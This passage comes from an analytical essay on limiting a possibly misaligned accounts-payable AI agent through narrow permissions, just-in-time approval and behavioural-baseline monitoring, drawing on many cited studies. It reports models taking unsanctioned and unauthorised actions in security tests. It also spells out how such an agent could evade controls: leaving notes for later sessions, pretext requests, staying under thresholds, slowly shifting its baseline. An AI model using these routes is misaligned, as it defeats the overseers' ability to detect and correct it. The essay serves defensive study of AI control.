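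Muruaga's threat model assumes that an adversary can't operate across sessions. That is a fair assumption about many hijackers, whose hidden text affects only the session that reads it. It fails for a misaligned agent, which brings the same goal to every session. A later copy of the agent could finish what an earlier one started, without instructions, if it found the data and recognised what it was for.

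Improper payments can also add up across batches. If the company limits each batch of invoices to $60,000 and runs one batch every working day, the limit permits up to $12 million in improper payments over 200 working days.

The company could keep the history from one session to the next, but then the banned pairs would soon severely limit the agent. Once it had read any bank details, it could never email an outsider again. To avoid this, the gateway would have to track where each piece of data goes, to block emails containing the bank details and allow others. Muruaga leaves this tracking to future work.

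### The confused deputy

Many of the attacks that survive call a permitted tool with the wrong details. They are usually examples of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. A user told it to save some output under the name of a file in that directory that held the billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The compiler had permission to write to that file but the user didn't, and the compiler had no way to tell that it was using its own authority to carry out the user's request.

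*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem for agents as one where an agent, acting on a user's behalf, accesses a resource that the agent may access but the user may not. For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent to list everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to do so. The remedy is for the agent to act with the user's permissions.

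Hidden instructions make the problem harder, because the user is often allowed to do what the agent does. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill. A message from another source tells the agent to use a different account, so the agent calls the payment tool, as it should, but pays the wrong person. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) systematically builds attacks that a check on action types can't catch, by keeping the expected tool and changing a single detail, such as the amount or the recipient.

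A gateway can catch some harmful tool calls that an agent's permissions allow by checking where details such as the payee came from. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns a company's written policy into fixed rules for tool calls. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, one rule allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or the account had paid before. The rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent sent the payment the attacker had asked for to a familiar payee instead, and the rule allowed it. It also refused a legitimate bill payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

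Both errors occur because the rule checks whether an account is familiar, when the company wants to know whether it owes the money.

A misaligned agent is pursuing its own goal and nobody has misled it, so it isn't a confused deputy. Checking the source of an account number still restricts it, because it can't invent a payee. But it can favour one approved supplier over another and still pass the check, because the account number comes from a trusted record.

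### When the task needs the banned combination

Suppose the company lets its accounts-payable agent read suppliers' bank details or email outsiders, but not both in the same session. This otherwise sensible rule would stop the agent from sending remittance notices, which require both actions because they tell each supplier what the company has paid and into which account.

Muruaga's design handles this by letting the declared intent lift the ban before the session begins. If the declaration explicitly authorises both types of action, the gateway removes that pair from the banned list. The agent can't do this itself, and Composition Soundness still holds for the remaining bans. But the theorem no longer covers the bank details that the rule was meant to protect.

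Suppose the batch has 40 invoices from 40 suppliers. If the company lifts the ban and sets no other limit, the agent can send any of the 40 sets of bank details to any address in the world. If the company restricts the agent to the suppliers' own 40 addresses, 1,600 pairings of details and address are still possible. Only 40 are correct, and the other 1,560 send one supplier's details to another. If each address can receive only the details from its own supplier's record, only the 40 correct pairings remain.

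That last step requires checking the email's contents as well as its recipient, which Muruaga's system leaves to other tools. An agent that writes its own emails could also slip another supplier's details into the text. A program could fill in a fixed template instead, as the Resilient Cyber newsletter suggested. That would keep the bank details fairly safe, mainly because the agent would no longer write the notices.

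*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves that some check on content is unavoidable. Suppose a gateway considers who is acting, for what purpose, with what class of data and through which channel, but ignores the message's content and length. If it allows a harmless message through a channel that outsiders can see, it must also allow a secret through that channel, because everything it considers is the same in both cases.

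They tested this with 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the permissions their system had granted. Without any defence, 18 leaked data. Their system reduced the number to three, all of which leaked data through comments in a public code repository where the agent was supposed to post. A monitor that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

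A small mistake in the permissions did far more damage than these clever attacks. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to them as a convenience, 30 of 45 simpler attacks succeeded.

Bans on combining permissions also interfere with ordinary work. Noyan derived the bans from the invented company's written policy and applied them on top of role limits, without the model that predicts each task's permissions. The bans removed only 11.5–13.6% of three departments' permissions but blocked 6–31% of their legitimate tasks. People in those departments would soon ask for exceptions, and each exception would let an agent combine a pair of permissions that had been banned.

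### What narrow permissions cost

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge least privilege by false refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents. The first two measures matter because a company can always get the attack rate to zero by switching the agent off.

Muruaga measured how much the checks reduced task completion, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairings of a task with an attack. With every check in force, the share of user tasks that the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points. It fell by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions that lacked only approval. Banking fell more than average with every check in force, from 68.8% to 50.0%, a relative drop of about 27%.

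*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a short-lived permit for each tool call. It checks the source of sensitive details and bans some combinations, much as Muruaga does. The agent must also state a purpose from an approved list, but the system doesn't treat that statement as evidence of good behaviour.

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the permissions for each task and revise them as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether each revision narrows or expands the permissions, and expansions need approval. In the May 2026 version, only 6% of revisions were expansions, so a person would have little to approve.

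*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the authorization decision on a separate computer that the agent can't access. A gateway there checks the user's identity and the details of each call. For banking tasks, it allows payments only to known payees.

| System | Model and AgentDojo tasks | Attack success, before → after | Points lost on tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | GPT-4o, all tasks | 45.6% → 5.1% | 3.1 |
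| AgentCap | GPT-5.4, all tasks | 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 |
| NOMOS | Gemma 4 26B, banking | 46.5% → 0% | 8.3 |
| Progent | Gemma 4 26B, banking | 46.5% → 5.6% | 16.7 |
| aiAuthZ | Claude Fable 5, banking sample | 0% → 0% | 20 |
| aiAuthZ | Gemini 3 Flash, banking sample | 0% → 0% | 20 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the models and tasks differ. NOMOS also ran the Progent test in the table, using permissions that a model generated automatically. When Muruaga ran an earlier version of Progent with permissions written by hand, it stopped every attack and lost about as much utility as Muruaga's own system. The quality of the permissions seems to matter at least as much as the software that enforces them.

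Who writes the permissions matters even more if the agent is misaligned. In their main test, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write its permissions. This is reasonable against a hijacker, since the model writes the first set of permissions before it sees any hostile text. But a misaligned model would already have the wrong goals when it wrote its own permissions. A company could avoid this by having a person or an unrelated model write them.

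### When the model resists without help

In the last two rows of the table, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Flash in 20 attempts each, even without the gateway. The gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. It also blocked seven calls that the two models made on the attacker's behalf, so their resistance wasn't perfect.

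*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) had a model choose an action once, then replayed the identical request under broad credentials and under credentials limited to the task. The study tested five small models, running locally, in 128 scenarios. Under broad credentials, between 8.9% and 37.8% of decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. Under task-limited credentials, none did. Hagverdiyev says a correctly enforced limit should produce this result, because the study counted an action as harmful only if it fell outside the task's permissions.

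Two larger commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, never chose such an action in 487 valid decisions under attack, so the study couldn't measure how much the limits would have protected anyone from them. In a pilot run, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice, and both payments were within its permissions.

Current models still need limits. Kodathala also tried eight other attacks on 15 models. Claude Fable 5 refused all of them and Claude Opus 4.8 refused half. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote more plausible attacks and gave the agents access to real cloud and database tools. Their attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 84.8% of the time on average. In Kodathala's banking sample, by contrast, no attack succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash when it had no added defence.

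None of these figures measures how often a model would misuse its permissions for a goal of its own. A model can resist an outsider's instructions without having the right goals, and a misaligned agent might be excellent at it because a hijacker would interfere with its plans too.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A better test would start with an agent that researchers know is misaligned. They could train two versions of one model, one with a hidden goal such as steering money towards three particular suppliers. Both versions would run the same simulated accounts department for 200 working days. The agents could read the policy, see which requests the gateway refused, and leave notes in the company's ordinary records for later sessions to find. A separate team would write the permissions without knowing the hidden goal.

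The researchers would repeat the exercise with a broad role, then with permissions cut to each task, and then with banned combinations and fixed payment details added to those permissions. Each time, they would record how much money the misaligned version diverted, which records it leaked, how much honest work the loyal version completed, and how many false refusals and requests for approval occurred. A goal that researchers train on purpose may affect the agent differently from one that arises by accident, so they should try several goals and more than one way of instilling them.

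The most informative number would be the money diverted as a share of the maximum the permissions allowed. With a $60,000 limit on each day's batch, that maximum is $12 million over the 200 days. Suppose the misaligned agent diverted $100,000 in total, under permissions that still let the loyal agent do nearly all its work. A company that could afford the loss would have good reason to think that limiting access was enough for this job. If the misaligned agent took millions under every set of permissions that let the loyal agent work, the company would need a way to tell the two agents apart.

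## Whether just-in-time privilege tests an agent's purpose

A company can limit an agent's permissions to what its task requires and still withhold them until the agent asks for them and says why. The agent then holds them only for a short period. Security engineers call this just-in-time privilege. The stated reason may help test the agent's purpose, but how well it does so depends on who reads it and what they can check it against.

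### From request to record

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has no standing right to pay anyone, only an identity that lets it log in and request that right. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends separating identity from privilege, because an agent needs some credential before it can request another, and the first one shouldn't give access to anything valuable.

When a batch of invoices falls due, the agent requests the right to release payments and gives a reason, such as "batch 88 is due today". A fixed rule, a person or another model then approves or denies the request. If the request is approved, the system issues a credential that expires after 15 minutes, and the agent uses it to make the payments. The log keeps the request, the reason, the decision and the payments.

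Many companies already handle human administrators this way. Microsoft's *Describe the capabilities of Privileged identity Management* lists much the same steps for its own service: access only when needed, start and end dates, specific approval, a written justification, notifications and a downloadable history.

Just-in-time privilege is meant to eliminate standing rights, which stay open whether or not anyone is using them. According to *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (2025), standing rights arise when a company can't easily update an employee's access automatically as circumstances change. HashiCorp argues in *From zero trust to continuous trust* that agents make the problem worse, because companies fall back on broad, long-lived permissions to keep work moving. It recommends, and sells, short-lived credentials that cover one task and expire automatically.

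### What a short window costs a thief and an agent

With a standing payment right, the accounts-payable agent can make payments 168 hours a week. If it instead gets ten 15-minute grants on each of five days, it can make payments for 12.5 hours a week, about 93% less.

A thief who copies the agent's payment token at a random moment in the week now has a 7.4% chance of getting one that works, and a working token will have seven and a half minutes left on average. That is a large gain for a control that takes so little effort. The gain is smaller if the thief steals the identity that requests the tokens, because he can then request new ones himself.

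A misaligned agent is in that position from the start. Let T be the number of hours a week that the right is open, and let a be the chance that the approver grants a pretext, meaning a request whose stated reason isn't the agent's real one. Then

P(thief's token works) = T / 168,

P(agent gets the access it wants) = a.

T doesn't appear in the second line, because the agent chooses when to ask. Shortening the window does nothing to a.

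A 15-minute grant also does little to limit the agent. It can make all 300 of its permitted payments in ten minutes, so it could misdirect the full $1.5 million under a single grant. A one-minute grant would limit it to 30 payments, or $150,000, but a company that wants that dollar limit would do better to write it into the grant.

So against a misaligned agent, nearly everything rests on the approver.

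### A rule can check the form of a reason

The simplest approver is a fixed rule, which can confirm that batch 88 exists, that its invoices are due and that this agent handles them. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a strict version in which the agent submits a structured "Justification Proof" instead of a prose explanation, on the grounds that explanations can be persuasive and still impossible to verify. The proof contains the proposed change, the system's current state, the policy that permits the change, a risk assessment, and limits on the action, the resource and the time.

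A rule of this kind would catch an agent that invented a batch, but not one that used a real batch as a pretext. The agent could wait until batch 88 is due, request the payment right for it with every field accurate, and use the same 15 minutes to pay a supplier for chairs that never arrived.

Rules also need purposes written in a form that software can compare. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no widely adopted vocabulary for describing the task purposes a person has approved, so the system that holds the data often can't enforce a purpose even when the agent states it honestly.

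### People approve most of what they see

A person can notice things that no rule mentions. The trouble is that people who approve agents' requests all day seem to stop looking.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative. Even so, the commands were meant to look dangerous, and a request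 made under a pretext would be harder to catch.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested people on subtler requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asking 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

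In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One of the seven was to read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. This study is more relevant to misalignment than most because no outsider had hijacked the simulated agent.

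*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) studied requests from phone apps. In six of its scenarios, the app requested access it plainly didn't need at that moment.

| Study | What the reviewers saw | Improper requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description of the action | 55.0% |
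| Hossain and colleagues | The action, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, with the relevant events linked | 24.2% |
| Yan | Every action the agent proposed | 40.3% |
| Yan | Only the actions that a model had referred to them | 46.1% |
| Yan | Only the actions that their own rules referred to them | 66.8% |
| Groschupp and colleagues | An unneeded request from a familiar phone app | 45% |

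Some of these approvals were reasonable. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call few users would mind. Without that item, the group's approval rate falls to about 32%.

In Yan's second group, the model correctly referred all seven excessive actions to its human supervisors, who then approved nearly half of them. This is the most discouraging result for anyone who plans to combine a model with a person. People who wrote their own rules did no better. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed each decision until they were most likely to say yes.

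Hossain and colleagues report more encouraging results, in which better evidence more than halved unsafe approvals. Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and the history of the work, taken from a recorder that does not rely on the agent's account of what it did. Linking the relevant events may have helped further, but the estimate is too uncertain to say. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show much less, typically one line with the raw command.

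Better evidence takes longer to read. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 33.2 seconds with linked events. Ten requests a day from one agent would take a supervisor little time, but 20 such agents would send 200. Deciding on those would take about 54 minutes a day with short descriptions and about an hour and 50 minutes with linked events, so a busy finance department would probably choose the short descriptions.

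Even careful reviewers may become less careful with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Over the same months, the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

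Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) say they click through familiar prompts and sometimes skip the review when short of time. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports and finds that the review step contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval.

Requesting approval less often, for larger pieces of work, might help. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Users may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently, but the rejection suggests that they read it.

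### Models judge actions better than reasons

In Anthropic's test, a second model acting as an automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%. The model did as well late in a session as it did early on. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed.

Models are less impressive at judging whether a reason is good. Groschupp and colleagues tested six models on the unneeded phone requests. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six requests, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. Some models accepted plausible arguments, such as the claim that a booking app needs the user's location because it offers a location-based service. These models are old now, and newer ones may do better, but the apps in the study weren't designed to deceive.

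*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests newer judges on a related problem, explanations of why a system denied a request. Three models rated whether the reasons in each explanation were correct, and gave 84–89% of them a high mark. Their ratings barely separated the explanations that would have got the requester approved from the rest, scoring between 0.56 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges did much better when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, although the weakest judge scored only 0.67. Explaining a refusal isn't the same as asking for access, but an approver should probably also ask a question with a definite answer, because asking whether a reason is good tends to get a yes.

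Anthropic's engineers went further and withheld the agent's reasons from the model that reviews its actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but nothing the agent writes about them. The engineers wanted it to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said", since an agent could otherwise talk it into a bad decision. When they also included the agent's messages and tool results, the reviewer did worse on their test of overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised.

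Judging actions without the agent's explanations, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real overeager ones. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for example, isn't consent to overwrite the project's history. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that its automated judge also sometimes read a permission more broadly than a person did.

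An agent that can try again is more likely to get through than these error rates suggest. Anthropic's system hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row. If each attempt has an 11% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed about 30% of the time. An agent that learned from each refusal would do better. A company should therefore investigate whenever an agent's pretext for access is refused.

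### Checking requests against a plan

In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) has a model write a plan, called an intent graph, before the agent starts. The model bases the plan on the user's objective and the list of available tools. The plan names the tools the task requires, fixes details such as a recipient where the objective determines them, and records which steps must come first. Ordinary code then compares each tool call with the plan in a few millionths of a second.

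Shavit tested this on the AgentDojo benchmark, using logs of an agent running on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The figures below cover 76 tasks that Shavit hadn't used to design the system. An attack counts as successful if the agent originally fell for it and the audit wouldn't have flagged the first harmful step.

| Check | Attacks that succeed | Honest tasks with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | None |
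| List of permitted tools | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Permitted tools and fixed details, with the user's own data free to read | 4.3% | 25.4% |
| Full plan, including the order of steps | 2.0% | 40.4% |

Most of the protection comes from the list of permitted tools. A simpler filter that comes with AgentDojo, in which a model picks the relevant tools from the task description, held the attack success rate to 6.5% without reducing the number of legitimate tasks completed. The rest of Shavit's system improves security by a few more points but flags many more legitimate tasks.

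To reduce those flags, Shavit added a second model that reviews only the flagged calls. This model receives the objective, the plan and the earlier calls, but not the documents the agent has read, so hidden instructions in them can't reach it directly. With the middle set of checks in the table, it cleared 7 of 28 honest calls and none of 226 harmful ones. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

These numbers come from replaying old logs. Shavit assumed that an agent would give up after a blocked call, which makes the defence look better, and that a blocked task would fail, which makes it look worse. A live trial with GPT-5.2 was inconclusive because the agent resisted all 20 attacks without any defence.

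The plan is trustworthy because an honest user wrote the objective. Shavit also simulated sessions in which a different person took over partway through, and in those sessions the audit did no better than chance. The newcomer's requests set a new objective, the model wrote a plan to suit it, and the calls matched the plan. A misaligned agent that writes its own reasons for access can likewise set the objective it is checked against. If the approver derives permissions from the agent's request, those permissions will fit whatever the agent intends to do.

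### A faster approver

Speed matters if a model has to approve every request. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that picks "allow", "ask" or "block" without first writing out its reasoning. They compared it with a larger language model acting as judge. Each supervised a live agent using AgentDojo's simulated tools on 64 ordinary tasks and 64 that included an attack.

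| | Jev-Guard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 51 of 64 | 57 of 64 |
| Review time per ordinary task | 1.33 seconds | 4.80 seconds |
| Actions refused during ordinary tasks | 25 | 3 |
| Policy violations found | 0 | 0 |

The difference in completed tasks could be chance. The bottom row is not evidence for or against either approver, because the agent committed no violations even without a guard. The researchers' checker could assess only 48 of the 64 attacks. No person was available to answer when an approver chose "ask", so the system treated that choice as a refusal, which may have prevented some honest tasks from being completed under Jev-Guard.

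In a separate test, Hu and colleagues shortened a data retention limit from 90 days to 30 and gave the classifier six actions that broke the new limit. The part of the model that chooses between options, which also makes the permission decisions, still classified all six as compliant. A company that changes its payment policy would therefore have to test whether its approver applies the new policy.

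### What asking adds when the reason proves little

Just-in-time privilege still does something about a misaligned agent, mostly through the parts that don't depend on believing it.

The agent can't grant itself access. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a system that checks software before it runs in the company's data centres. Google says the system limits what employees can do alone, whether they are malicious, have lost control of an account or were given access by mistake. The same limit can apply to an agent, provided that the approver doesn't share the agent's flaw, as a second copy of the same model might.

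The request also gives somebody a chance to refuse. As Noyan points out, an agent, however clever, can't misuse a credential that the company never issued. If the company becomes suspicious, it can stop approving the agent's requests, and the agent's last payment right will expire within 15 minutes even if nobody cancels it. Chains of agents that pass credentials to one another make this harder.

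Finally, the stated reasons form a record that auditors can check later. CERT NZ's *Enforcing the principle of least privilege*, which is government guidance, advises organisations to record the justification for administrative access for this purpose. An auditor with a week can compare a reason with delivery notes and bank statements, which an approver with 30 seconds can't. Suppose the auditor checks a random 10% of requests and always recognises a false reason. An agent that has lied 20 times then has an 88% chance of having at least one lie exposed. This gives the agent an incentive to state only true reasons, and so to abuse access only when it has a real task that justifies the request.

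### Telling honest requests from pretexts

None of these studies measures how often an approver grants a request when an agent pursuing its own goal invents a pretext for it. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were conspicuous, Yan's simulated agent had no hidden goal, and Shavit's attackers never wrote a justification. Improper requests were also far too common, making up half the decisions in the study by Hossain and colleagues, so a reviewer had good reason to stay alert.

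A direct test could use the two models from the 200-day accounts experiment, one loyal and one with a hidden goal, and have both write their own access requests. The misaligned model could practise against the approvers until it learned which reasons they accepted. Some of its pretexts should be false and others true but irrelevant, because records can expose only the false ones.

Pretexts should be rare, perhaps one request in 200. Measuring a 10% error rate to within three points takes about 400 pretexts, which means 80,000 requests. A model could review them quickly. People would need about 740 hours at 33 seconds per request, which is expensive, but a company that sells approval software could easily afford it.

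The test would split each kind of approver into two groups. One group would see the agent's stated reason and the independent records, and the other would see only the records. If the first group caught more pretexts without also refusing more of the honest requests, the stated reasons would contain useful information about the agent's purpose. If it caught fewer, the reasons would be misleading approvers, and the company should keep them for the auditor but hide them from the approver.

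## Whether behavioural baselines reveal a wrong goal in time

Besides having an approver judge an agent's requests before it acts, a company can watch what the agent does with its access, in the hope that a wrong goal will eventually show up as unusual behaviour. This requires a behavioural baseline, a model of the agent's normal activity that a contextual trust algorithm can compare with what the agent does next. An alarm is useful only if it sounds before the agent has done most of the damage and the people who receive it still take alarms seriously.

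### From 30 records a day to an alarm at 100

Rose and colleagues describe a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a workday. A contextual trust algorithm may send an alert if she suddenly asks for more than 100.

This example contains every part of a baseline. It uses one feature, the number of records she opens per day. The system watches her for a learning period to find her usual range, then measures how far each new day falls outside it. The threshold of 100 determines when the system responds. Here it raises an alert, though Rose and colleagues also allow for extra authentication checks or a refusal.

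Some of these checks suit people better than agents. Asking for fresh proof of identity can catch a thief using a clerk's account, but a misaligned agent can supply the proof. Rose and colleagues would also flag an accountant who logs in at night from an unfamiliar place, but an agent may work every night from the same server, so this check may not flag it.

An agent can also misuse its access while staying below the threshold. If the accounts-payable agent had the clerk's baseline, it could open 70 more supplier records a day than it needed and copy all 12,000 in 172 working days without an alert. A threshold of 40 would increase this to 1,200 working days, but an ordinary busy day would then set off the alarm. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of agents, leaves the choice of threshold to the user for this reason.

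Newer systems compare whole sessions instead of single counts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, turn the record of each session into a graph whose nodes are steps, such as tool calls and messages, and whose edges show how the steps depend on one another. A neural network converts the graph into a list of numbers, z, so that sessions that work in similar ways get similar numbers. The system trains only on benign sessions and sorts them into 150 clusters, each with a centre cₖ. The distance of a new session from normal is then

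S = minₖ ‖z − cₖ‖²,

the squared distance to the nearest centre. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that fewer than 1% of the benign training sessions exceed it.

### One harmful session in 10,000

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it isn't when harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, of which one is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises about 100 false alarms a day and, on average, 0.9 true ones. The probability that a given alarm is true is

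0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%.

Analysts would have to dismiss about 111 false alarms for each real one. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing each day's alarms would take nearly 17 hours, enough work for two people. The analysts would probably get careless, much as the testers in Anthropic's permission study caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they saw.

Catching every harmful session would raise the share of true alarms only from 0.9% to 1.0%. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could flag only about one benign session in 11,000.

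Current tests are much too small to show that a detector is this accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on 562 benign sessions, and it flagged about five. Even if it had flagged none, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 0.5%. A company would need roughly 33,000 benign sessions without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was low enough.

A second check helps a good deal. If another detector with the same error rates reviews the flagged sessions, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about one false alarm and 0.8 true alarms remain per day, so nearly half of the alarms are real. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because whatever makes one detector flag an honest session may make the other flag it too.

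Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic ran a two-stage search of this sort, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The scan didn't look for departures from a baseline, but the same base-rate problem applied.

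One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. That delay is acceptable for an investigation, but an accounts department would want to detect such an incident sooner.

### What detectors have caught so far

Researchers have only recently begun to test anomaly detection on agents. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review from August, found no work among the papers it covered that directly addressed anomaly detection at the level of an agent's execution. A few such studies do exist, and their results vary widely.

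*TraceAegis* (2025) finds units of work that stay stable across normal runs and checks whether new runs meet the conditions for those units. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on sessions labelled as benign or attacked. Because the training data included both kinds, this isn't strictly a baseline, and the problem should be easier. The last column of the table shows how many false alarms each detector would raise in 10,000 benign sessions.

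| Detector and test set | Harmful sessions caught | Benign sessions flagged | False alarms per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet, Agent-SafetyBench | 100% | 0.89% | 89 |
| Skynet, ATBench | 82.7% | 0.89% | 89 |
| TraceAegis, ATBench (run by Zhang and colleagues) | 34.6% | 3.38% | 338 |
| Zavrak's graph network, RAS-Eval | 76.9% | 10.7% | 1,070 |
| Zavrak's decision trees, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 710 |
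| Zavrak's decision trees, ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% | 2,740 |

Skynet looks by far the best, but I suspect its test was easier. Its benign sessions came from simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping, while its harmful sessions came from a different collection, ATBench. A detector could therefore do well partly by flagging unfamiliar tasks. Zavrak's classifiers had to separate harmful ATBench sessions from safe ones in the same collection, which is closer to what a company needs, and they did far worse.

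Zavrak also measured how much a careless test can inflate a detector's score. One version of the detector used only metadata, such as which tool the agent called and how long the response was. It scored 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing, when the test included tasks from the training data. On new tasks it scored 0.64, because it had mostly learned to recognise tasks.

The breakdowns by type of failure or attack are the most relevant to misalignment. ATBench includes 135 sessions that went wrong because of the agent's own failings, without an attacker, and Skynet caught 75.6% of them. Zhang and colleagues say these sessions are among those that most resemble benign work. An agent that pays the wrong approved supplier changes only the details it passes to a tool. In one run, Zavrak's graph network caught just 36.8% of the 57 attacks that changed only such details.

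It's hard to tell from these figures whether the alarm would come in time. Zavrak's detector runs after the session has ended. Skynet can rescore a session after every step, usually in about a tenth of a second or less, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many steps a harmful session gets through before Skynet flags it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) avoids the delay by blocking any consequential tool call that falls outside what it has learned from legitimate runs, but a false alarm then blocks legitimate work instead of just wasting an analyst's time.

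### When the agent teaches the system what is normal

A baseline shows departures from past behaviour, so it can't show that the past behaviour was wrong. Suppose three suppliers together normally receive 10% of a company's payments, and a misaligned agent steers extra payments to them, raising their share to 12%. The change would stand out clearly from chance, at three standard errors, after about 2,025 payments. At 300 payments a day, that would take just under a week. By then the agent would have misdirected about 40 payments, worth up to $200,000.

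If the agent has favoured these suppliers since its first day, however, the system learns that 12% is normal and never raises an alarm.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a representative set of benign sessions is available for training. That is reasonable if the threat is an outsider who arrives after the learning period. With a misaligned agent, someone would first have to review the sessions from that period and remove the bad ones, and reviewers will miss some. UK AISI refined its monitor for cheating several times and still treats its count of detected attempts as a lower bound.

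An agent can also move the baseline gradually. If the system keeps updating the baseline, an agent that opens 1% more records each day will go from 30 a day to 100 in about four months, and no single day will look unusual.

A monitoring system can compare a human clerk with her colleagues. That works less well for copies of one model, which may all favour the same three suppliers, although they won't always behave identically. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test, so comparing runs would have shown a difference. But a system that learned from all 43 runs and flagged only the most unusual 1% would probably have treated those nine as normal.

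Agents built on another developer's model are a better peer group, but they can't be assumed to be honest. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found similar problems in other providers' models, although Mythos 5 was worse.

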